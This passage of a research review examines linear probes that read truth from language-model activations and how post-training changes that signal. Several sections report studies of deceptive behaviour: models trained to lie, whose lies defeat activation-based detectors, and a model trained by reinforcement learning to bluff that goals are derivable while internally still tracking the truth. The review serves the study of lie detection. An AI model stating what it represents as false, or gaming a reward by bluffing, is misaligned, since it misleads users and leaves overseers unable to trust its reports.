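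These are the effects of directions from city statements and their negations:

| Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Difference in means had by far the largest effect on the smaller model, although all three probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A probe can also become more accurate while its effect on the model shrinks. When Marks and Tegmark added statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to a training set of "x is larger than y" statements, the probes became more accurate on the Spanish statements, but the false-to-true effect of difference in means on the 13B model fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

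One control weakens the causal evidence. Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from nonfactual text that differed only in whether its last token was likely. On the 13B model, the difference-in-means version of this direction still had a false-to-true effect of 0.70. In the Spanish statements, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the model assigns to the text, so this intervention can't clearly separate truth from probability. A stronger test would use statements where the true version is less probable than the false one.

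### Three signals that are easy to confuse

The claim that a model "knows it's wrong" can mean several things. Azaria and Mitchell use Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, as an example of how a model can go wrong. A researcher could give the model the sentence "Tiztoutine is in Niger" and test whether its activations mark the sentence as false. Or the researcher could ask the model where Tiztoutine is and test whether the activations predict that its answer is wrong. A third test is whether the model recognises the name Tiztoutine at all, which the activations might reveal before it starts to answer.

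These signals can come apart. A model may recognise a famous person and still give the wrong date of birth, or guess correctly about someone it has barely encountered. The classic studies did not all read the same one:

| Study | Text the model processed | What the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | Mostly statements supplied by the researchers | Whether the statement is true |
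| Marks and Tegmark | Statements supplied by the researchers | Whether the statement is true |
| Li and colleagues | Questions with supplied answers | Whether the supplied answer is right |
| Orgad and colleagues | Answers the model generated | Whether the model's own answer is right |

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues probed attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and used the resulting directions to make answers on TruthfulQA more truthful. Marks and Tegmark exclude question-and-answer text like this from their definition of truth. For example, they don't treat "What country is Paris in? France" as having a truth value, because it isn't a statement.

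For hallucination research, the most useful signal is usually whether the model's own answer is right. Success at classifying statements supplied by researchers is limited evidence that a method can detect this. The model would often never have written the false statements it is given, so its activations may reflect how improbable they are. That clue is missing when the model hallucinates, because it generates text to which it assigns a high probability. Farquhar and colleagues trained a classifier on models' own answers, and its AUROC was only 0.687.

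In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report a similar figure, 0.693, for what they call hallucination detection. They too supplied the answers, pairing questions with right and wrong candidates, so the result doesn't directly measure how well their probe would catch a model's own errors.

None of the four studies in the table isolates the effect of whether the model recognizes the entity, which can easily contaminate a probe for answer correctness. Models make more mistakes about obscure people and places, so a probe could predict errors by detecting unfamiliar names. It would then miss confident mistakes about famous people and places. When researchers supply the statements, they can include one true and one false statement about each subject, so that familiarity doesn't predict the label. They can't do this with the model's own answers, but they can check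 whether the probe still separates right from wrong answers among equally well-known subjects.

### Choosing the layer, the token and the number of labels

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on how to set up a probe. Its truth dataset has more than a million statements built from Wikidata facts. The statements come in minimal pairs, which differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and its false partner names the Marine Corps, which is the true answer for someone else. The statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace or record label, and the relations in the test set don't appear in training.

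They built this data partly because existing datasets were too easy. On each of 14 public safety datasets, a classifier using only which words and word pairs occurred, without a language model, had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. Minimal pairs remove most such clues, but not all. One relation in the truth test set concerns given names, where the spelling of the full name often reveals the answer, and a classifier using only the text reached 0.85 on it.

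Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models with between 32 and a million labels, and measured error as 1 − AUROC. They compared a linear probe that reads one layer at the last token with a larger probe that reads every layer at every token. With a million labels, the larger probe's error in the Qwen2.5 family followed

$$E(N) = 0.147\,N^{-0.216},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.216}$, or 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 at half a billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The 7B model has about 7.6 billion parameters, for which the formula gives 0.095, and its measured error was slightly above 0.10.

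The same form fitted four other families, but the effect of doubling ranged from a factor of 0.76 in Qwen3.5 to 0.93 in Ministral-3. A researcher therefore has to fit the law to each family before using it to predict the error at the next size. Across tasks, families and both kinds of probe, 72% of these predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error.

The law for truth probably combines two effects. The labels come from a database, and a small model may never have learned where Bruce Darnell served. A larger model knows more of these facts, so its probe would improve even if truth were no easier to read from its activations. For a related dataset on sycophancy, Wu and Wei kept only facts that a half-billion-parameter model judged correctly, and a study of truth probes could apply the same filter. (Post-trained models had somewhat lower probe error than base models of the same size in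 most of their comparisons.)

Probes also need fewer labels on larger models. Wu and Wei estimate that the last-token linear probe gets halfway from guessing to its best performance with about 1,800 labels at half a billion parameters, 100 at 7 billion and 15 at 72 billion. The larger probe needed roughly 2,100 at 7 billion, and didn't overtake the linear one until there were at least 10,000 labels. A study with a few hundred labelled statements should therefore use the last-token linear probe. Replacing that probe's linear classifier with a small neural network made almost no difference, even with a million labels.

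Armstrong and colleagues found no gain from raising the number of training questions from 50 to 100, but this doesn't show that 50 are enough in general. Their test questions came from the same benchmark as the training questions, and they estimated only an average difference, which stabilizes with few examples. In Wu and Wei's truth data, the linear probe's error on the 7B OLMo-3 base model fell from 0.21 with 1,000 labels to 0.11 with a million.

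The best layer for the linear probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through each of the seven Qwen2.5 models. It was layer 19 of 28 in the 7B model and layer 64 of 80 in the 72B model. Using the last layer raised the error by 0.018 to 0.085, and the increase was largest in the smallest models. This fits the common view that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. In Azaria and Mitchell's tests of OPT, the best layer was the 20th of 32 (63%), and Armstrong and colleagues found the best depth between 56% and 70% in five models.

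Marks and Tegmark used a much earlier layer in Llama 2 13B, the 15th of 40, because patching had shown that activations there affected the output. The layer where truthfulness is easiest to read may not be the one that most influences the output, so researchers should state which they were looking for. Whatever the criterion, they should choose the layer on separate validation data, because otherwise the best score among dozens of layers will be inflated.

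Most studies read the activations at the last token, because the model has processed the whole text only at that point. When Marks and Tegmark instead read the final word of a statement, just before the full stop, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, clustered together whether they were true or false. Wu and Wei also tried learning how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. This was worse than using the last token alone with 100 labels, but with 10,000 it lowered the error by 0.025 to 0.046.

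### Probes that read something other than truth

True statements tend to be more plausible than false ones, so a probe could score well by detecting text to which the model assigns high probability. Negated statements can test for this, because the likely completion is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, Llama 2 70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the text's log probability is 0.85, but in the negated versions it is −0.63. Probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like these, where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better, especially when the training data included negated statements. This is good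 evidence that the activations carry information about truth beyond plausibility.

But Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reported that Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which were trained only on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing "not". *Truth is Universal* (2024) explains the failure with two directions in the model's activations. True statements all lie on the same side along one direction, but along the other, those containing "not" lie on the opposite side from those without it.

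Put the general direction on the first axis and the switching one on the second, and suppose they are at right angles. True affirmative statements average $(a, b)$ and false ones $(-a, -b)$, while true negated statements average $(a, -b)$ and false ones $(-a, b)$. A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements alone finds the direction $(2a, 2b)$. Its score for the average true negated statement is

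$$2a \cdot a + 2b \cdot (-b) = 2(a^2 - b^2).$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, the score is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels the second coordinate and leaves only the general direction.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the balance between the switching and general directions changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the switching direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and the general one about 10%. As the formula would predict, probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning that they almost always scored false statements above true ones. At layer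 12, the layer that *Truth is Universal* analysed, each direction explained about a third. In the middle layers the general direction dominated, and probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. Using the right layer or more varied training data can therefore largely fix the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, so that failure doesn't show that the model lacks a general signal.

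Even a consistent difference in activations may reflect the wrong contrast. Armstrong and colleagues first looked for a correctness direction by comparing a question followed by its right answer with the question alone. The difference was very consistent across questions, but it mostly marked the presence of an answer. When they used the direction to choose among multiple-choice answers, Gemma 2 2B scored 27.6%, compared with 44.4% when it picked the most probable answer. When they compared right answers with wrong ones instead, the score rose to 66.5%.

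Probes can also depend on familiar wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) changed the form of statements without changing whether they were true, and found that true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less probable under the model. A user's typos or unusual phrasing could have the same effect, so a probe meant for real conversations needs testing on text that contains them.

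### How the task and the prompt change the direction

Testing a probe on tasks it wasn't trained on helps show whether a model represents truth along a single direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared linear probes with a small neural network and found good transfer to negations and other logical variations of the training statements, but weaker transfer to benchmark questions such as those in TriviaQA. Orgad and colleagues, who probed models' own answers, also found that probes transferred only between similar tasks. They concluded that models encode several kinds of truthfulness.

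Task difficulty explains part of this. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list, which required only simple geography and counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained some signal that the first probe missed. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one arithmetic operation did much worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. The harder statements are also longer, so the researchers can't completely separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

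Comparing the directions themselves gives a similar result. Armstrong and colleagues found that correctness directions from a science benchmark, a biology test and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular in two small models, with cosine similarities below 0.15 in absolute value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) This measure needs a baseline, because estimates of the same direction from 50 noisy examples can differ considerably. Splitting one dataset in half and comparing the two resulting directions would show how much of the difference between datasets is due to noise.

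Changing the prompt can have as large an effect as changing the task. Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts about cities, the truth directions learned by the two sets were almost orthogonal. When they tested the first set on activations from the second prompt, accuracy fell sharply at some layers but not at others. Probes trained with differently worded instructions learned similar directions, so asking for a judgement at all seems to have mattered more than the wording. A control with the same final punctuation mark gave consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge.

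One likely explanation is that when a model is about to answer "yes" or "no", its activations at the last token already encode that answer, and the probe detects it. The bare statement doesn't call for such an answer. If this explanation is right, the two probes may measure different things even though their labels are identical.

Two orthogonal directions can both separate true statements from false ones. If true statements average (2, 2) and false ones average (0, 0), either coordinate alone is enough. Only a transfer test can show whether a probe fails under a new prompt. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, the instruction sometimes improved transfer between tasks. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts without the instruction, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

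This matters especially for instruction-tuned models, which people almost always use with instructions and a chat template. A probe trained on bare statements may fail in a chat even if it performs well in a paper's evaluation. It is safest to collect training activations under the prompt where the probe will run, and to report its performance under at least one other prompt. Poulis and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how strong the effect is in larger ones.

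### Whether a probe can measure belief

A probe that passes all these tests may still not track what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that, even if language models have beliefs, there are conceptual reasons to doubt that such methods would find them. Researchers label statements by whether they are true, since they have no labels for what the model believes. They use clear, uncontroversial statements, for which truth coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify. A probe that detected whether most people accept a statement would score just as well. CCS uses no labels but has the same problem, because a statement and its negation can't both be widely accepted, just as they can't both be true.

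Marks and Tegmark concede the point for their own data. More varied data can rule out particular alternatives. Their likely-text control did this for plausibility, and common misconceptions could separate truth from popular opinion. But if a probe marks a misconception as true, truth labels can't be used to tell whether it learned to detect popular opinion or correctly detected that the model believes the misconception.

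Levinstein and Herrmann are open to the idea that machines can have beliefs. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a post about the paper, they reject arguments that language models couldn't have beliefs, point out that tracking the truth can help a system achieve other goals, and say that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise argue that a model trained to predict words can represent the world, and that memorisation and shallow shortcuts don't fully explain its behaviour. These arguments make it more plausible that there is something for a probe to find, but they don't show that any particular probe has found it.

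Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) proposes that, to count as a belief, a representation must be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Existing experiments test versions of these conditions. They measure accuracy on new statements, coherence by checking for consistent verdicts on negations, uniformity by transfer between topics, and use through interventions. Current probes do fairly well on simple facts but much less well on uniformity, because their directions change with the task and the prompt.

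The hardest test is a model that states what it believes to be false, because the probe's result then has to contradict the model's output. *Did You Lie?* describes 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning gives evidence that they believe the opposite of what they say. Among ordinary models prompted to lie, detectors worked better on the more capable ones. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie.

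## Comparing the internal signal before and after training

Probes can separate true statements from false ones in both base and instruction-tuned models. There are three main accounts of what post-training does to the signal these probes detect. It may leave the signal as pretraining made it, make it easier to read, or change how it affects the model's answers. Each account has some good evidence, and they don't exclude each other.

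### Frozen and refitted probes

To compare a model before and after tuning, researchers can fit a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged, as a frozen probe, to the tuned model. They can also refit the probe on the tuned model's activations.

A frozen probe and a refitted probe can give different results. Suppose that in the base model, activations average (2, 0) for true statements and (0, 0) for false ones. If training moves the average for true statements to (0, 2), the frozen probe no longer separates the classes, because it scores activations along the first coordinate. A refitted probe separates them as well as before, because the signal has rotated without getting weaker.

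A frozen probe's accuracy can also change because training shifts its scores relative to the cut-off. Suppose a probe classifies a statement as true if its score is above 0. In the base model, two true statements score 4 and 2, and two false ones score 1 and −2, so the probe classifies three of the four correctly. If training lowers every score by 1.5, it classifies all four correctly, although the order of the statements hasn't changed. AUROC depends only on the order, so it equals 1 before and after training. A change in accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that truth has become easier or harder to read.

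### Truth directions that transfer to the tuned model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that post-training preserves the signal. The study compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, plus an SFT-only version of each. It fitted a difference-in-means probe to each model, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. It used six sets of statements and always tested the probe on a set left out of its training.

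These are the accuracies for Llama, in percent:

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 81.06 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish translations | 97.16 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.72 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Classes of animals | 97.20 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
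| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

On city statements, the Instruct model's own probe was right 94.65% of the time, and the frozen probe from the base model was right 95.91% of the time. Across the six sets, the frozen probe did between 2.3 points worse and 3.8 points better than the Instruct model's own probe. For Mistral, the range was from 0.2 points worse to 4.7 points better. The frozen probe should have done clearly worse if post-training had moved the truth direction far.

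On the cities set, training may also have done more than preserve the signal. The same base probe scored 81.06% on the base model and 95.91% on the Instruct model, so the activations must have changed. Either the true and false statements moved apart, or their scores shifted relative to the probe's fixed cut-off. Du and colleagues reported accuracy rather than AUROC, so their figures can't separate these explanations. The average increase on the other five sets was only 1.5 points.

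Du and colleagues also tested whether the base model's direction affects the tuned model's output. They added it to the tuned model's activations while the model labelled statements "TRUE" or "FALSE", and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model becomes certain of the opposite label. In the Llama Instruct model, the effects across the six sets were 0.62 to 0.88 for its own direction and 0.66 to 0.90 for the base model's direction. The results for Mistral were similar.

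The same paper used activation patching to map where each model stores facts. In Llama, the maps for the base and Instruct models had correlations above 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Du and colleagues set the weaker half of the effects to zero before comparing the maps, so the high correlations mostly show that the same few positions matter in both models. They then copied activations between models, which almost always worked from the base model to a tuned one but often failed in the other direction. The tuned models could still use the base model's representations, but they had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

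Du and colleagues dropped the Mistral SFT model from the probe experiments because it did no better than guessing on these statements, leaving results for only three of the four tuned models. The Llama SFT model comes from the Tülu 3 project, while Meta trained the Instruct model separately, so the two aren't successive stages of the same training process.

The statements were also simple sentences that the researchers supplied without a chat template. The paper's main text describes computing the direction from prompts with four labelled examples, but its appendix describes bare statements. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions can change with the prompt, so a direction that persists through training under one prompt may not be the one that matters in a chat.

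### The refusal direction did change

Du and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusal, computing each model's refusal direction from the difference in its activations between harmful and harmless requests. Adding the Llama Instruct model's own direction to its activations made it refuse all 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Removing its own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%.

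This contrast makes the truth result more convincing because it shows that the method can detect when post-training has changed a direction. The contrast is also plausible, since representing whether a statement is true can help a model predict ordinary text, whereas developers train it to refuse.

The contrast is less clear than these figures suggest, because the base model's refusal direction partly carried over to the Llama SFT model, making it refuse 85% of harmless requests. The base model also refused only 21% of harmful requests, which may have made its refusal direction hard to estimate.

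### Neurons that predict hallucination before and after tuning

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the signal in individual neurons, the units in each layer whose outputs add up to part of the layer's update. They used the models' own answers, which makes their evidence more relevant to hallucination than evidence from labelled statements. They asked each of six instruction-tuned models every TriviaQA question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining. Checking for agreement among samples would miss these consistent errors.

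For every neuron $j$ and token $t$, they measured how large the neuron's contribution $h_t^{(j)}$ was relative to the total output $h_t$ of its part of the layer:

$$\frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

They averaged this over the tokens of the answer and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which Gao and colleagues call H-neurons, made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons in each model. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that used only these neurons, with the accuracy for the same number of random neurons in brackets:

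| Model | TriviaQA | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |

On TriviaQA, classifiers using H-neurons were 14 to 20 points more accurate than those using random neurons in every model. On questions about invented entities, such as a medicine with a made-up name, the H-neuron classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43.1% of the time, which is worse than random neurons. Mistral 7B's reached 91.1%, but random neurons reached 80.9%, so the gain was only about 10 points. Gao and colleagues describe the neurons as robust across kinds of hallucination, but the Llama result is a clear exception.

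When the classifiers were applied without retraining to answers from the corresponding base models, AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models on all three question sets tested, and above 0.86 for both Mistral models on TriviaQA. So the pattern that predicts errors in the tuned models already exists before post-training.

Post-training also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. Gao and colleagues ranked all neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least), so random neurons would average 0.5. The H-neurons in Mistral Small averaged about 0.97. The reported averages for the Gemma and Llama models were above 0.58, so the tendency may be fairly weak in some of those models.

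Next, they multiplied the H-neurons' outputs in the tuned models by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted a false premise (in one example, that cats have feathers), followed a misleading passage, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, or carried out a harmful instruction. The trend wasn't always steady. As the factor rose, Gemma 3 4B, for example, gave in to users' doubts more often at first and then less often.

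Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons encode a general tendency to comply, which produces false answers when the model doesn't know the right one. However, they compared H-neurons with random neurons only for detection. Amplifying random neurons would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. They also amplified H-neurons only in tuned models. The same neurons might predict errors in a base model but start to influence compliance only after post-training.

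### Truth becomes somewhat easier to read

In an appendix to their work on scaling laws, Wu and Wei found that a probe refitted on the tuned model usually does better than one fitted on the base model. If post-training only preserved the signal, the two should do about equally well. They fitted linear probes on the base version of OLMo 3 and on checkpoints from after SFT, after DPO and at final release, and scored them by 1 − AUROC, where lower is better.

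| Model and number of labels | Base | Post-trained checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 labels | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| 7B, 1 million labels | 0.111 | 0.096 (final) |
| 32B, 1,000 labels | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| 32B, 1 million labels | 0.072 | 0.062 (final) |

With a million labels, the errors of each model's three post-trained checkpoints were within 0.002 of each other, so nearly all the improvement had happened by the end of SFT. With 1,000 labels, DPO lowered the 7B model's error further, from 0.16 to 0.14, but didn't help the 32B model. The overall improvement was larger with fewer labels, as one would expect if SFT made the signal stand out more from the other information in the activations.

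These gains are small compared with those from pretraining. The 7B model's error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining and 0.111 in the released base model, a fall of 0.175. Post-training lowered it by another 0.015.

Results from other models mostly agree. Qwen2.5-Instruct had a lower error than its base model at all seven sizes, by 13% to 40% with 100,000 labels. The post-trained 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 had errors about 0.005 higher than Wu and Wei's scaling law predicts for a Qwen3.5 base model of that size. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the base model's error was predicted, not measured.

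Part of the gain may come from the format. Wu and Wei presented each statement as a user's message, using the same template for base and tuned models. SFT trains a model on conversations, so it could improve how the model processes a message without changing its representation of truth. Repeating the test with bare statements would help show whether the format contributed. Some of the gain could also come from facts learned in SFT.

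Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a similar pattern in the 7B version of OLMo 2, but they tested the model on facts supplied in the prompt. The prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text, and then asks for the task paired with one of the names. They fitted a probe to identify the right task from the activations at the end of the question.

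| Stage | Probe accuracy | Wrong answers out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 78.7% | 194 |
| After SFT | 95.3% | 58 |
| After DPO | about the same | 49 |
| Final | about the same | 48 |

The probe and the model's answers improved together, mostly during SFT. This is evidence about faithfulness to a prompt, and it may not extend to facts a model must recall from pretraining. Ravulapalli and Chadha also note that parts of their data and code aren't public, which limits attempts to reproduce the result. Comparisons between released checkpoints can't show whether SFT improved the model's representation of the pairs or mainly its ability to retrieve the right one when asked.

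### When training moves the direction

The close match that Du and colleagues found on simple statements doesn't hold everywhere. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared probes for ordinary truth with probes for sycophancy. The two probe directions were more similar in base models than in chat models, and probes trained on one transferred to the other much better. Post-training seems to have made the activations behind sycophantic falsehoods less like those behind other false statements. A probe trained on plain factual statements could therefore stay accurate on those statements after post-training but miss cases where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear.

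Reinforcement learning can also make a frozen probe, one fitted before training and left unchanged, less accurate. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a model during training on a coding reward. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. The gap shows that the frozen probe became a worse fit for the later models. The refitted probe's decline suggests that the information also became harder to read, although refitted probes showed no clear trend in another of their measurements.

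A frozen probe can still work after the direction rotates, as long as the new direction is close enough to the original. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this for distilled models, which learn by imitating another model. A probe's successful transfer therefore doesn't show that the direction is unchanged, so researchers should also report the angle between the original and new directions.

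### Training can change the answer while the signal remains

The clearest evidence for a change in use comes from *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to make a model bluff. Each problem gave the model some facts and rules and asked whether a goal followed from them. The model could answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that did follow. It received a reward of $b$ for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof, and a reward of $r$ for answering "underivable", but only if a checker accepted the list.

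If the checker accepts a fraction $p$ of the model's lists, then on a problem where the goal doesn't follow, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. Bluffing earns more when $b > pr$. The model started with $p = 0.77$, so with $r = 1$ and $b = 0.9$, an honest attempt would earn 0.77 on average and a bluff 0.9. When bluffing earned sufficiently more than an honest attempt, the model came to call at least 80% of the underivable problems derivable.

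Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe before this training to separate derivable problems from underivable ones, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. But at its original cut-off, the probe labelled 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable, because their scores had moved past the cut-off while staying below those of the derivable problems. In the runs that ended with honest models, the probe was still 91% to 99.6% accurate at the original cut-off.

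The AUROC shows that the collapsed models kept the distinction, although the frozen probe's accuracy alone would suggest that they had lost it. Bottman and Oblomkov describe these models as still representing the truth but no longer reporting it. That description may be a little too simple. The probe's scores moved in the same direction as the answers, so the probe may partly measure which answer the model is about to give.

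The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's answers stop matching information in its activations, but not how often ordinary post-training does this. The model had only 3 billion parameters and was already instruction-tuned, the puzzles were artificial, and the researchers deliberately chose a training signal that rewarded unsupported claims.

SFT can have a similar effect on more ordinary questions. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, a 2025 paper on recovering honesty after fine-tuning, training on a question-answering dataset made a model less likely to admit ignorance. Probes fitted on the fine-tuned model still separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with a high AUROC at every layer. The model could apparently still tell them apart but had become worse at expressing the difference.

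### Recognising a name and deciding to answer

The internal signal that determines whether a model abstains may reflect whether the model recognizes a name rather than whether a statement is true. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions, each active on only a small share of text. Some of these directions respond to people, films and places that the model can recall facts about, and others respond to unfamiliar ones.

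Researchers used autoencoders trained on a base model to find directions that track whether the model recognizes an entity, then changed the activations of its chat version along them. This could make the chat model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about entities it didn't know. Little in a base model's training encourages it to abstain, so the researchers suggest that chat training reused an existing recognition signal to control refusals.

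Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's default response to a user's question is "can't answer". Features that respond to familiar entities suppress this default and let the model answer. A familiar name can trigger this suppression even when the model lacks the particular fact, and the answer is then a guess. This would explain why a model might decline to answer a question about an obscure person but give a confident wrong answer about a famous one.

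Ferrando and colleagues found that the recognition signal exists in a base model before chat training, but this doesn't show what the chat model connects the signal to. Anthropic traced that connection in a finished chat model but did not compare it with a base version. Together, the two studies make it likely that post-training connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Neither study shows which training stage did this.

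### Why all these findings can hold

Training can leave the internal direction that separates true from false claims unchanged, while moving the two groups slightly further apart along it and changing how strong the signal must be before the model makes a claim.

Suppose a probe's scores for true and false claims form two bell curves with the same spread, and let $d$ be the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Then

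$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. OLMo 3 7B's error of 0.111 before post-training corresponds to $d = 1.73$, and its error of 0.096 afterwards corresponds to $d = 1.85$. Post-training moved the two curves about 7% further apart.

Suppose the model asserts a claim whenever the claim's score is above a threshold. With a threshold halfway between the curves, raising $d$ from 1.73 to 1.85 would lower the share of false claims it asserts from 19% to 18%. If training instead left $d$ at 1.73, and so left a probe's AUROC unchanged, but moved the threshold to half a standard deviation below the centre of the false claims, the model would assert 69% of the false claims. It would also assert 99% of the true claims, up from 81%.

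Real models don't apply a single threshold to a single score, but the example shows why a small change in the signal's readability may matter much less than a change in how the model uses it. It also shows how a model can become overconfident without a change in its truth direction. Du and colleagues checked whether the extra confidence came from "entropy neurons", which make the next-token probabilities more or less spread out without changing their order. The base and tuned models had mostly the same entropy neurons, so these don't explain the difference.

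### What probe transfer can't show

A probe transfers successfully when the pattern fitted on one model also predicts the labels in another. If the base model's probe detects plausibility instead of truth, it may transfer perfectly and detect plausibility in the tuned model too.

Transfer also gives little information about what the model does with the signal. When a probe finds the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, the information may still have reached the model's output scores, and the error can come from choosing the highest score. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which the right answer is either A or B. The model always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always answers A, because 0 is the higher score. A probe on the activations could find the right answer every time, but so could anyone who looked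 at the score for B.

To test for a real loss, researchers can fit one classifier on the final activations and another on the output scores, then compare them on the same questions. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for a small base model, Pythia 1.4B. They found that at the end of pretraining, the activation classifier had no clear advantage on the questions the model got wrong, but the test was too small to rule one out.

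Adding a direction to the activations gives stronger evidence that the model uses it, but the direction may push the model toward saying "TRUE" without doing what the model's own truth signal normally does. Du and colleagues measured how the model labelled supplied statements, and a direction that changes those labels may have much less effect on whether the model invents a date of birth.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

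Staged checkpoints allow researchers to test all three accounts on the same model. A researcher could ask the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of Tülu 3 the same factual questions, pool their right and wrong answers, and run every version on the whole pool. Each probe would then score the same text. Otherwise, a probe might seem to improve because the later versions made errors that were easier to detect. Using only questions that the base model sometimes answers correctly would reduce the effect of any new knowledge.

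The researcher would then make four measurements at each stage. If only one account were true, the results should look roughly like this:

| Measurement | Signal preserved | Easier to read | Changed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a frozen base probe | Steady | Steady or rising | Steady |
| AUROC of a refitted probe | Steady | Rising | Steady |
| How often the model gives false answers that rank equally high on the probe | Steady | Roughly steady | Changes |
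| Effect on answers of adding the base direction | Steady | Roughly steady | Probably changes |

Most existing studies lack the measurement in the third row. It ranks the false answers in the pool by probe score, from lowest to highest, and compares how often each version of the model gives answers of the same rank when asked. Rank is better than the raw score because scores can shift along with the answers, as they did in Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models. The researcher should count abstentions separately, since a model may stop giving a false answer by abstaining or by switching to another one.

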